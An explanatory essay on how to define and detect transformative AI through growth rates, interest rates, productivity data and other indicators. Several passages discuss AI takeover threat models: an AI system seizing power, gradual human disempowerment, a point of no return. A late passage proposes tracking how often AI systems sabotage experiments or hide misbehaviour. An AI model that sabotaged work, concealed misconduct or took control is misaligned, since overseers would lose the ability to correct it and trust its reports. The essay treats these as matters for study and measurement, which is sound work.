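Some of these forecasts are compatible with the survey, which covers only the United States and stops at 2049. An economist could expect American growth of 3.5% in the late 2040s and still think world growth might reach 30% by 2100. But in the survey's rapid scenario, AI can do most human work by 2030. The models in which automation makes growth accelerate would then predict very fast growth well before 2045, unless adoption took decades. Even in that scenario, the typical economist surveyed thought there was only a one in ten chance of growth above 7% in the late 2040s. The AI experts' combined answers implied about the same chance of growth above 10%.

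Nobody has a track record on questions like this. The superforecasters earned theirs mostly on geopolitical events, and no advanced economy has sustained 10% annual growth except while catching up with richer countries or recovering from a war.

### The interest-rate test

Investors lose money when they are wrong, so their behaviour is a useful check on survey answers. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, propose looking at real interest rates, which are interest rates minus expected inflation. People have less reason to save now if they expect to be much richer in ten years, or to have died by then. When people save less, borrowers have to offer lenders a higher rate.

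In the simplest model,

$$r = \rho + \frac{g}{\sigma}$$

Here $r$ is the real interest rate and $g$ is growth in consumption per person. $\rho$ measures impatience and rises with the risk of extinction. $\sigma$ measures how willing people are to move consumption from one year to another, and is unrelated to the elasticity between tasks. If $\sigma$ is 1 and $\rho$ is 1%, growth of 1% a year gives a real rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

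Share prices are harder to interpret. Faster growth would raise future profits, but higher interest rates would make those profits worth less today, and extinction would make shares worthless.

Using data from up to 89 countries, Chow and colleagues found that when expected growth rose by one percentage point, real rates typically rose by about half a point. But changes in expected growth explained no more than a tenth of the changes in real rates. The evidence on extinction risk is less direct. For example, people in Malawi saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives.

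The 31% also assumes that investors are certain. Suppose instead that growth will be 1% a year for 20 years, and that there is a probability $p$ that it will then jump to 30% for ten years. In the same model, the yield $y$ on a 30-year inflation-protected bond satisfies

$$(1+y)^{-30} = (1-p)\,1.02^{-30} + p\,(1.02^{-20} \times 1.31^{-10})$$

| Chance of the boom | 30-year real yield |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
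| 10% | 2.3% |
| 20% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 4.1% |
| 100% | 10.9% |

The yield rises slowly at first as the chance of a boom increases, because nearly all of the bond's value comes from the future without a boom. In the boom, people are so rich that an extra dollar hardly matters to them. A 10% chance of extinction before the bond matures would have almost the same effect as a 10% chance of the boom. The test can show whether investors are confident that explosive growth or extinction is coming within 30 years, but the effect of a one in five chance would be hard to distinguish from the many other influences on interest rates.

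### Real rates in 2026

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) used low real interest rates as evidence against advanced AI arriving soon. The 30-year real rate in the United States was 1.6% in May 2023 and had risen to 2.75% by 31 March 2026, according to Halperin in the Mercatus Center podcast interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). He said this was the highest in 20 to 25 years but still within the normal range. On 19 November the ten-year real rate was 2.89%, according to *US-Anleihen* (2026), a German market report.

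Halperin thinks interest rates are too low for markets to strongly expect 30% growth in the near future. He accepts that a rise to 5% growth would be hard to detect, and he thinks a much larger acceleration is possible in the long run. The original online post by Chow and colleagues left open the possibility that rates were low because investors were badly underestimating AI.

The rise in yields since 2023 is weak evidence that investors have come to expect explosive growth. Morningstar's *What's Actually Driving Bond Yields Higher* (2026) attributes much of this year's increase to a strong economy, helped by spending on AI. Before adjusting for inflation, the two-year yield had risen by 1.17 percentage points by early October and the 30-year yield by only 0.49. Investors who expected a boom in the 2040s would have pushed up the 30-year yield much more than the two-year yield. Heavy borrowing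 by AI companies to build data centres can also raise interest rates now, whether or not the investment leads to explosive growth.

### Why rates might not rise

The evidence hardest to reconcile with the test is how bond yields move when companies release new AI models. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) studied US government bond yields around 30 releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were largest around releases that led users of the forecasting site Metaculus to expect general AI sooner.

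In a standard model, a fall of this size means the average release either lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or lowered the yearly chance of extinction or unlimited abundance by about 0.1 points. If thirty such revisions to growth all lasted, they would add up to 1.5 points, most of rich countries' normal growth in output per person. It seems unlikely that investors became that pessimistic during an AI boom, so either the effects fade or the model is missing something.

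Faster growth from AI may not raise interest rates if the gains are unequal. In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, AI speeds up growth from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero, according to Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). The gains go mainly to people who own risky assets, and those who expect to lose income have reason to buy safe bonds, which pushes yields down. Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), gives the opposite result. In that model, people compete for wealth before AI arrives because wealth will determine how much AI labour they control, and one-year rates rise to between 10% and 16%.

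Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, offer another explanation for the falling yields. Faster growth would bring the government more tax revenue and make its bonds safer, so investors would accept a lower return. Uncertainty could also lower rates, since people save more when they don't know whether AI will make them rich or poor. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds, however, that yields rose around releases of models that anyone can download and fell around releases of closed models. That might mean investors care about who will receive the profits, but there were too few releases to tell.

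New goods could also weaken the interest-rate test, as Chow and colleagues acknowledge. If AI keeps producing things that people badly want, an extra dollar may be worth as much to them in 2050 as it is now, even if they are richer by then. The prospect of growth would then give them no reason to save less. The new goods that hold down measured GDP growth in Trammell's examples could therefore also hold down interest rates.

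The risk of extinction would still raise rates in that case, but other losses of control might not. After a coup, the new rulers might keep paying the country's debts while the economy grew at 3%, and investors who expected this would have little reason to demand a higher rate. If real rates did rise to 10%, it would be unclear from the rates alone whether investors expected rapid growth or extinction.

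## What the economic data show so far

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the national accounts. An annual rate is how much the economy would grow if it kept up the same pace for a year, so output rose by about 1.1% in those three months.

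Single quarters are a poor guide to the trend. A chart in Brown (2026), *U.S. economy races ahead with 3.4% growth in third quarter*, shows growth rising from 0.1% in early 2025 to 4% in the next quarter, then falling to 0.2% by the end of the year. Growth over the four quarters to September 2026 was about 2.2%, almost the same as the 2.1% for 2025 reported in MFD.RU's *ВВП США в III квартале вырос на 4.3%* (2026), a Russian market report. BEA also revises its figures a lot. It first put third-quarter growth at 3.4%, then raised it to 4.3% less than a month later, partly because of new data on software prices, according to The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026).

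Productivity growth has improved, but it is hard to credit AI with much of the improvement. According to official figures in The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), output per hour in American business, excluding farms, was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. It has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. The period of faster growth began almost three years before ChatGPT's release, and growth over the past year was no faster than the average since 2019. In the late 1990s, when firms were adopting the internet, productivity grew by 2.5% a year, according to an opinion article in Gulf Times.

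### Building AI and using it

So far, the construction of data centres is much easier to find in the GDP statistics than the effects of using AI. Construction adds to GDP even if nobody ever does anything useful with the data centre, while using AI adds to GDP only if it helps people produce more.

American companies now spend about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, on data centres and their equipment. Jason Furman's *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) uses the Federal Reserve's main model of the economy to estimate that the increase in this spending had raised GDP by only about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. It assumes that three quarters of the additional spending, including construction, goes to imports, which don't count towards GDP because they are produced abroad. Higher share prices, which encourage shareholders to spend more, bring the total effect to about 0.6%. These are effects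 on the level of GDP since mid-2024, so the effect on yearly growth is smaller.

*The AI Buildout and the Economy*, by the Federal Reserve economists Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), estimates AI's contribution to GDP growth each quarter. It adds up the contributions of software, data centres, power facilities and computing equipment, then subtracts net imports of computers and parts. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports the results. In the last quarter of 2025, the spending added 0.75 percentage points to growth and imports subtracted 0.61, leaving 0.14. In the first quarter of 2026, AI accounted for 0.73 points of the 2.1% growth. By the third quarter, imports of computers and chips roughly offset investment in computers and software, according to Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026).

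Even these estimates are too broad, since the categories include ordinary office software and power lines that have nothing to do with AI.

Furman believes that AI use is also starting to raise productivity slightly, but he calls the signs debatable and leaves them out of his estimate. Soto and colleagues compared industries where AI can do a lot of the work, such as finance and information, with others such as construction and hospitality. Productivity has grown faster in the first group, but this was already true before AI tools arrived, and there has been no clear break since.

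### Nordhaus's tests and the Transformation Tracker

In 2021 the Nobel laureate William Nordhaus asked whether the economy was approaching a "singularity", a point after which improvements in computing and AI would make growth rise rapidly. He proposed six signs:

- Capital can easily replace labour.
- Productivity growth is rising.
- Capital's share of income is rising.
- The stock of capital is growing faster than output.
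- Computers and software make up a rising share of capital.
- A growing part of productivity growth is missing from the official accounts.

He concluded that the singularity was not near. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* describes a tracker that updates his work. It still tracks productivity growth, capital's share of income, and computers and software. The lab found no timely, consistent estimates of how easily capital replaces labour or of how much productivity growth the national accounts miss. It dropped the ratio of capital to output because automation could push the ratio up or down. The ratio might rise if companies built many machines before automation raised output much. But in the robot economy described earlier, where $Y = AK$, the ratio is $1/A$, which falls as better robots produce more for each dollar of capital.

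The lab added other measures, which brought the total to 12. These were its ratings on 1 July 2026:

| Indicator | Evidence of transformation |
|---|---|
| Growth of output | Neutral |
| Growth of TFP | Neutral |
| Growth of output per hour | Neutral |
| Ten-year real interest rate | Mild |
| Capital's share of income | Strong |
| Capital's share of the price of electronics, including all suppliers | Neutral |
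| The same share in the industry where it is highest | Neutral |
| Computing and communications equipment, as a share of business equipment | Mild |
| Software, as a share of software and R&D | Mild |
| Software and R&D, as a share of business assets | Strong |
| Growth of energy use | Neutral |
| Growth of electricity generation | Mild |

To rate an indicator, the lab fits a trend to past data, usually from 1997 to 2019. It then simulates many later histories in which the indicator stays near its 2010 level, apart from its usual fluctuations. If the indicator's average over the past year is higher than 95% of the simulated values, the lab calls this strong evidence of a transformation. An average higher than 80% to 95% of them is mild evidence, and one in the bottom 20% is evidence against a transformation.

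The lab's verdict was that it saw no decisive evidence of transformation. Chance alone would put about one in five indicators at mild or above, which is two or three of the 12, and six got there. But several of the six overlap, and a trend that began long before modern AI can count as strong evidence because the comparison is with 2010. Both of the indicators rated strong were simply continuing to rise as they had before. (Labour's share of business output has since fallen to 53.0%, the lowest since records began in 1947.)

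The most direct test of a robot economy is the share of the price of electronics that goes to owners of capital. If machines could make chips and computers without people, that share would be 100%. It has been flat or falling slightly. Third-quarter growth was strong but came too late for the July ratings. It probably would not have changed the output rating, because the lab uses one-year averages.

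### What OpenAI's agents could do by late 2026

AI's abilities were improving much faster than any of these indicators. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimated how often the company's AI agents complete research tasks unaided. The success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

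When asked what they would give up to keep the agents for three months, OpenAI's researchers gave a median answer of 40% of their team's staff. In October, each researcher ran the equivalent of 5.7 working days of agent time per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes…* (2026).

Some of the rise in success rates may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate. Agents also make mistakes in work that looks finished, so people have to check it closely. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) points out that running more experiments doesn't establish that science is moving faster.

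This activity is tiny compared with the national economy. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. If 2,000 researchers used that much every day of the year, the total would be $1.75 billion, or about 0.005% of American GDP. Any large effect on growth would have to come from what the research leads to, or from similar use in millions of other jobs.

### Where AI can go missing in the accounts

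The detailed tables behind American GDP have no separate entry for AI, though they have entries for three kinds of powered circular saw blade for woodworking. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026), economists at the Bureau of Economic Analysis, explain in *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* that AI is mixed in with other products under chips, software, data services and research. They expect that new government surveys to measure AI separately would take many years.

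However, spending recorded in the wrong category still counts toward GDP. A reader of the newsletter Import AI raised this objection to claims that GDP overlooks AI, asking what value AI adds that is not already in consumption, investment, government spending or net exports. There are several possible answers, some much bigger than others.

Statisticians often treat chips as parts of other products, so they may miss some of the chips that technology companies buy for their own data centres. The Overshoot's *The Macro Impact of AI on GDP* estimated from 2025 data that GDP would be about 0.4% higher if it fully included investment by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Goldman Sachs also thinks the statistics undercount chips. It expects AI investment to add 0.6 percentage points to growth in 2027 with chips included and 0.2 points without them (*AI to stay dominant force behind US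 business investment in 2027*, 2026).

**AI used inside firms.** GDP counts only final goods and services, so the AI that a law firm buys is an input, like its electricity. This is correct as long as statisticians measure the firm's own output well. Suppose AI lets the firm draft twice as many contracts, and competition halves the price. Revenue stays the same, so real output will appear unchanged if statisticians miss the fall in price, even though it has doubled. This is a real danger in services, where statisticians often calculate output from revenue. Similarly, BEA estimates research inside an AI company from what the company spends, so a laboratory that learns twice as much on the same budget appears to have done the same amount of research.

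**Free services.** Many people use chatbots without paying. Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, and four co-authors developed a measure called GDP-B that includes the benefits of free services. They ask people how much they would have to be paid to give up a service for a month, and they actually pay some of them to do it so that people answer honestly. They estimate that including Facebook would have added between 0.05 and 0.11 percentage points a year to American growth. In 2025 Brynjolfsson and Avinash Collis used a similar survey to estimate that generative AI gave Americans $97 billion of benefits in 2024 beyond what they paid for it, or about 0.3% of GDP.

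**Reorganisation.** A firm that adopts a new technology has to retrain people and redesign how they work. The time spent on this counts as an input, but the improved organisation doesn't count as output, so measured productivity is too low at first. Later the firm benefits from investments that statisticians never recorded, and measured productivity growth is too high. Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named this pattern the productivity J-curve in 2021. They calculated that counting unrecorded investment connected with computers and software would make the level of American TFP at the end of 2017 15.9% higher than the official figure. This gap built up over decades, so it reduced measured growth by well under a percentage point a year.

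AI gets better and cheaper so quickly that spending on it is a poor measure of how much of it people get. In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) found that the price of AI output of a given quality falls by about 94% a year. They treat AI as a separate country that imports electricity and labour and exports the output of its models. This country's GDP was about $250 billion in 2025, similar to the revenue of American airlines, and its real growth was about 2,600% a year.

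### Could the missing amounts hide a transformation?

If the US economy were growing by 30% a year, the official figures would be understating growth by about 28 percentage points. At the economy's present size, that would be more than $9 trillion of unrecorded output in the first year, almost 40 times the whole AI economy that Korinek and McKelvey describe. Counting the missing chips, the free chatbots and the reorganisation would add only a fraction of a percentage point each.

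Only the adjustment for quality could be much bigger. Korinek and McKelvey calculate that growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025 if all the improvement in AI's quality had passed directly into the final goods and services people buy. That would have put growth in 2025 at about 6%, a historic acceleration but still far below 30%.

They present this as an upper bound, and it depends heavily on the prices used. The AI economy was about 0.35% of American GDP in 2024 and 0.8% in 2025, while its real output grew nearly 28-fold. That increase would add about 9 percentage points to GDP growth at 2024 prices, but less than 1 at 2025 prices. Chain-weighting averages the two to get about 5, close to their figure, but when prices fall this fast the average is a poor measure of how much better off anyone is. The price index also relies on benchmark tests,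 and a model that scores higher on them may be no more useful to someone who wants an email rewritten.

Korinek and McKelvey don't claim that AI is distorting the headline figures much today. They accept earlier findings that mismeasurement of the internet and other digital technology was real but too small to explain the productivity slowdown. They think AI could turn out differently, because those technologies helped people work, while AI may replace workers. If it does, the amount of human work AI supports would no longer limit the size of the measurement error. The possibility of larger errors in the future is a good reason to improve the statistics now.

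### Three explanations for ordinary growth

Slow adoption, lasting bottlenecks and poor measurement could each explain why growth has stayed ordinary while AI has become so capable. Poor measurement looks like the weakest explanation, at least for now, because the gaps in measurement are too small to account for the missing growth. It also couldn't hide a boom in physical goods, because producing them would take much more energy, and that would show up in energy data.

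There is good evidence that adoption has been slow. *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026) reports that 37% of American workers used generative AI by August 2025. But surveys of firms suggest that most use is still shallow. Agents that can finish half a day's work are also very new, and a model released in November could not have affected third-quarter GDP. Companies have kept some of their best models off the market.

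But slow adoption cannot explain the limits that remain at OpenAI, where researchers use agents about as heavily as anyone in the world. People there still have to set priorities, check results and do the tasks at which agents usually fail. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), the company said in September that tasks which are hard to automate could hold back research as they took up more of its researchers' time. This is the weak-link argument applied to a single laboratory. The company also named computing power as a possible limit.

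In any job, a large gain on one task can produce a much smaller gain in total output. If a programmer spends 30% of the week writing code and AI doubles the speed, that saves 15% of the week. The programmer can then do about 18% more work, if colleagues can review it and customers want it. Soto and colleagues give this as one reason experiments find large gains on single tasks while national productivity hardly changes.

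Both explanations are probably right, and current data cannot show how much each contributes. OpenAI's success rates roughly doubled in seven months, so some of today's bottlenecks may not last. Better data over the next few years should help to separate the explanations:

| What to watch | Slow adoption | Lasting bottlenecks | Poor measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that have used AI heavily for several years | Much more productive than similar firms | Only slightly more productive | Similar revenue, but far more contracts, designs or programs completed |
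| National growth once heavy use is common | Rises | Stays near 2% | Stays near 2% until statisticians correct it |
| Pay for work that AI cannot do | Little change at first | Rises faster than other pay | No clear prediction |

The US Census Bureau already asks firms every two weeks whether they have used AI. Asking how much of their work AI does would be more useful. Soto and colleagues also recommend tracking whether productivity grows faster in the industries most exposed to AI than in others. A separate account for AI within the national accounts, and regular GDP-B surveys, would show whether the measurement gaps were growing.

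These data would not reveal a shift of control. They record what people buy, produce and earn. A day of an AI agent's time, for example, costs the same whether a researcher checks its work or accepts it unchecked. A falling labour share shows that workers receive less of the income from production, but not whether they can still vote out a government or switch off a machine. If a company keeps a model for itself, the accounts mainly record the cost of developing and running it, however much influence the model has.

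OpenAI researchers who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. They said they developed ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long. Even a record of who had each idea would not show whether people could still reject the ideas they disliked.

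## What the evidence means for defining transformative AI

A definition of transformative AI based on growth, like the economic data, cannot show whether people could still overrule the AI systems. The alternatives are to define transformative AI by the growth it could cause if people used it wherever profitable, by what it can do, or by whether its effects are irreversible. All three are harder to check than a growth rate.

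### Faster productivity growth

In *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2025) also use economic data to define transformative AI, but set a lower threshold than 30% growth. They define it as AI that raises TFP growth to at least three to five times its historical average. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes on his blog, they say this could happen because AI leads to new goods and production processes, makes cognitive labour far more abundant, or creates new kinds of organisation.

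TFP in American private business grew by about 1.2% a year between 1950 and 2023, so the definition requires 3.6% to 6%. If capital grew as fast as output and earned 35% of income, output per worker would then grow each year by

$$\frac{3.6\%}{1-0.35} \approx 5.5\% \quad \text{to} \quad \frac{6\%}{1-0.35} \approx 9.2\%$$

No leading economy has sustained growth like that, but it is less than a third of the rate that counts as explosive.

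One clear advantage of TFP at the moment is that a boom in building data centres doesn't raise it. That becomes a disadvantage in a robot economy, which can grow quickly without better technology. Suppose each robot can build 1.2 robots a year, and a quarter of output goes into new robots. The number of robots and output both grow by 30% a year. Because robots do all the work, capital earns all the income, and TFP growth is 30% minus 30%, or zero. The AI in this economy is not transformative under the TFP definition, even though output grows by 30% a year. This is an extreme example, since robots that capable would probably do research as well.

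It is also unclear how long the faster growth would have to last, and how anyone would show that AI had caused it. Chad Syverson, in a paper for the Economic Innovation Group (2026), notes that the recent rise in American productivity growth began as the pandemic eased, when unusually many people were changing jobs and starting businesses. He thinks AI could be contributing by now, and becomes a more plausible cause the longer the faster growth continues. A tripling of TFP growth would be much easier to notice than this rise, though ruling out other causes might still take years.

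### Practically irreversible change

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, complain that nobody had said what a change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would involve. They argue that the common feature of transformative technologies is that they cause practically irreversible change, which no group could undo, however motivated, knowledgeable or well resourced. Trying to give up electricity now, for example, would probably kill enormous numbers of people.

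Irreversibility alone is not enough, because the QWERTY keyboard would qualify. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone therefore also consider how many areas of life a change affects and how large it is, which gives them three levels:

| Level | What changes irreversibly | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | One area, such as war or education | Nuclear weapons |
| Transformative | Most important areas of life | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
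| Radically transformative | Most areas, with radical changes in measures of human progress | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

Only the bottom row matches what Karnofsky meant by transformative AI. In the middle row, "transformative" means something like electricity, which never brought growth anywhere near 30%.

The narrow level is the most relevant to control. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought AI surveillance and autonomous weapons could reach it without any further technical advance. They accepted that the effects might spread much further if surveillance led to robust authoritarian rule. This is a difficulty for their scheme, because a government that nobody can remove is a change in one area of life that gives a few people power over every other area.

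Kokotajlo's point of no return is a narrower kind of irreversibility, since it concerns only people's ability to reduce the risk from AI. *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* argues that anyone planning a career around AI risk should care more about this date than about the date when AI systems visibly take charge. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, the point of no return has passed even though a superhuman AI is still confined to a laboratory and nothing has gone wrong yet. Nobody knows how to make such systems safe, other developers will soon have their own, and there isn't enough time to convince them of the danger.

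People might not recognise the date when influence is lost, even afterwards. Kokotajlo says the loss may already have started. The date also depends on whose influence is meant, and he means that of people working to reduce AI risk, who could lose theirs while governments still had plenty.

### What AI can do

Economists who want to plan for transformative AI still usually define it by its abilities. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) uses the strict definition from *The Economics of p(doom)*, under which machines do every valuable task better than people. It then compares ways of sharing the gains when AI is only a tool, when it fully automates some essential tasks, and when it automates all of them. *The Economics of p(doom)* suggests that growth could then rise towards 20–30% a year, the pace at which computing power has historically accumulated, but this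 is a prediction and not part of the definition.

Even the economists behind the TFP definition have used a definition based on abilities when it suited their purpose better. In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek say they asked contributors to a conference volume to assume a "country of geniuses in a data center", a phrase from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He meant millions of AI systems at least as able as the brightest people in nearly every cognitive field, each working 10 to 100 times as fast. The contributors had to work out what such AI would do to the economy, and a definition that required fast productivity growth would have assumed part of the answer.

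Thresholds short of full automation are harder to define. The investor Vinod Khosla's proposed threshold is AI that can do 80% of the tasks in 80% of jobs. In a 2024 draft of their research agenda, the economists objected that the list of human tasks keeps changing, and that people have probably already automated more than 80% of what workers did in 1800. Karnofsky avoided this problem by referring to the jobs of 2016.

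People can also disagree about whether a particular model meets a definition. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The commentator Dean Ball claimed that Claude Opus 4.5 more or less qualified. Cotra disagreed, partly because the model couldn't yet run a vending machine at a profit.

In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra has since proposed a milestone that she hopes will be harder to argue about, which she calls a self-sufficient AI population. This means AI systems, with the robots, chip plants and power stations they need, that could keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human died. She thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. To reach the milestone, AI must be capable enough and people must have deployed it throughout the supply chain.

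Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* calls AI self-sufficiency a late milestone and suggests that weaker versions would be more useful to policymakers. These could measure how many people a given population of AI systems would need to keep it going, and whether those people would need any expertise. The article also accepts that AI systems might take over the world while still relying on people for physical work, so control could shift long before self-sufficiency became a concern.

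### Four cases

Each of the following cases could matter as much as the Industrial Revolution:

- **Growth explodes and people stay in charge.** In a scenario called Plan A, which Rodriguez and Cox summarise, countries monitor one another's AI projects and deliberately limit growth, which still reaches about 85% a year by 2032–33. The scenario's authors put the chance of something like it at 5–20%, with roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even then.
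- **Production becomes practically unlimited, but measured growth stays low.** Machines do all the work, and people spend most of their money on new goods whose output grows slowly.
- **Control shifts while growth is ordinary.** A small group or an AI system takes power using AI that is too expensive, or too secret, to affect the economy.
- **Growth explodes and people gradually lose influence.** Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, call this "relative disempowerment". People stay wealthy, but AI systems make more and more of the economic decisions, until almost all activity might serve AI operations that mean nothing to anyone.

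The table shows whether the AI in each case would count as transformative. For the last row, it shows whether people would have passed the point of no return.

| Definition | Explosion, people in charge | Unlimited production, low growth | Control shifts, ordinary growth | Explosion, influence fades | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World growth of 30% | Yes | No | No | Yes | Easy, after some months |
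| 30% growth if used wherever profitable | Yes | No | Sometimes | Yes | Needs a growth model |
| TFP growth of 3–5 times the average | Usually | No | No | Usually | Takes years |
| Better than people at every task | Usually | Yes | Sometimes | Eventually | Tests cover part of it |
| Practically irreversible change | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it lasts | Yes | Hard until long afterwards |
| Point of no return | No | No | Usually | Eventually | Perhaps never |

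If AI transforms the economy but measured growth stays low, it won't meet any definition in the table that uses GDP. Trammell notes that TFP has the same flaws as real GDP because economists calculate TFP from real GDP. Cotra's condition about profitable use doesn't help, since people in this case already use AI wherever it is profitable.

The condition does help in some cases where control shifts while growth stays ordinary. A cheap and very capable model that a company keeps to itself can still be transformative under Cotra's definition. But few firms could profitably use an AI that costs $10,000 an hour, so such an AI might win a political struggle without meeting her definition. If it were worse than people at handling objects, it wouldn't meet the strictest definition based on abilities either.

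Applying Cotra's definition also requires assumptions about how growth works, so two forecasters could agree on everything an AI system can do and still disagree about whether it is transformative. A system that could do all cognitive work would not be transformative in Jones and Tonetti's model, where bottlenecks keep the gain in output small, but it probably would be in Epoch AI's GATE model.

The two explosions are the hardest cases to tell apart because they could have the same growth, the same TFP and the same AI systems, and both would be practically irreversible. They differ only in whether the point of no return has been passed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment: people have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's direction, and they will never again have a realistic way to regain it. Until the second condition holds,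 people could still reverse the change.

But the point of no return leaves out both cases in which life changes completely while people stay in charge. It is therefore a poor definition of transformative AI, though a good one of when it is too late to act.

### What growth models can establish

Growth models can show which conditions lead to fast growth, such as machines that do all the work, and which prevent it, such as essential tasks that always need people. These results follow from the models' assumptions and don't depend on when the technology arrives. The models are much less reliable for predicting how fast the economy will grow or when growth will speed up. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, reviews the field and concludes that predictions of output after general AI arrives depend radically on the assumptions.

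The models cannot show who makes decisions. In the equation for the robot economy, $K$ is the stock of machines, regardless of who owns or controls them. A democracy that taxed its robots and shared the proceeds could have the same growth as a country whose AI systems were accountable to nobody. Trammell and Korinek acknowledge that AI could change the balance of power between countries, but their review covers only output, wages and labour's share of income.

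Growth models also cannot settle Kokotajlo's question of whether growth would rise before or after a shift of control, because they help to date only the rise in growth. A model that correctly predicted a growth explosion in 2035 would be compatible with a shift of control in 2030, in 2040 or never.

### The case for keeping growth

Growth still has advantages that none of the alternatives can match. Statistical agencies publish growth figures and their methods, and the records go back far enough to show how extraordinary 30% would be. Two people who bet on whether world output will grow by 30% in any year before 2040 will be able to settle the bet, but they might still disagree in 2050 about whether humanity had passed a point of no return.

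Very fast GDP growth is hard to fake. A government might exaggerate its growth by a point or two, but it couldn't pass off 3% as 30%, because other countries would expect to see new power stations, factories and freight traffic. An AI company, by contrast, can announce that its latest model is generally intelligent, and may have commercial reasons to do so.

A definition based on output doesn't require anyone to guess in advance which tasks AI will do or which industries it will change, because all of AI's effects on output count.

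Sustained growth of 30% caused by AI would be excellent evidence that AI had transformed the economy, but growth of 3% would be much weaker evidence that it had not. Definitions of transformative AI should therefore treat explosive growth as sufficient but not necessary.

### Other indicators

Trammell doubts that any single number could replace GDP for every purpose. To measure well-being, he favours an index based on interest rates and how much people would pay to reduce their risk of dying. He tentatively accepts GDP growth as a guide to how fast the world will seem to change, provided that people's attention follows their spending.

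The 2024 draft of the economists' agenda lists 19 kinds of indicator, including computing power, wages, share prices and inequality, and warns that none is likely to have a sharp boundary where transformative AI begins. No indicator on the list measures who makes decisions, although the draft raises the concentration of power as a research question.

**Market value and revenue.** Revenue shows what customers already pay for AI, while market value also reflects what investors expect. Kokotajlo prefers market value to world GDP as a guide, but market value depends on the profits investors expect. If competition drove the price of AI towards its cost, the technology could transform the economy without making its developers very valuable. A secret government project would have no market value. A high valuation also wouldn't show whether investors expected people to stay in charge.

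**Automated AI research** is probably the most useful early indicator, because it matters both for explosive growth and for scenarios in which people lose control of AI development. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 ways to track it and its effects. Some are fairly simple, such as the number of human researchers or the share of research spending that goes to computing power. Others concern the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. A company could record how its researchers spend their time, how often AI systems try to sabotage experiments or hide misbehaviour, and how many errors in AI-written work escape review.

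None of these measures is enough on its own. Computing's share of spending could rise because a company was training larger models, even if people were doing as much of the research as before. Chan and colleagues are more concerned about combinations, such as companies using AI for more high-stakes decisions while the AI's work contains more defects. Companies hold most of the data and may not want rivals to see it, so the paper suggests that they report some of it to governments confidentially, perhaps as industry-wide totals. Outsiders can already estimate the number of researchers and the use of computing power from public sources.

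**Energy use.** Trammell suggests energy use as a measure of how quickly civilisation is consuming the resources within its reach. It would be less informative about digital goods than physical ones, and less informative overall if machines became much more efficient. It would also reveal little about a hundred copies of an AI advising a political faction. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) treats data centres' electricity demand, AI investment and firms' use of AI as preconditions for a deeper change in how businesses work, not as proof of growth.

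**Delegated decisions.** Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes and how much money AI systems can spend without supervision. Chan and colleagues suggest that AI companies keep lists of what their AI systems may do without human approval. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) classifies real conversations with Claude by how much control individual users hand over. Its scale runs from users who keep full control and get help only with technical or low-stakes tasks to users who leave many decisions in different parts of their lives to the AI.

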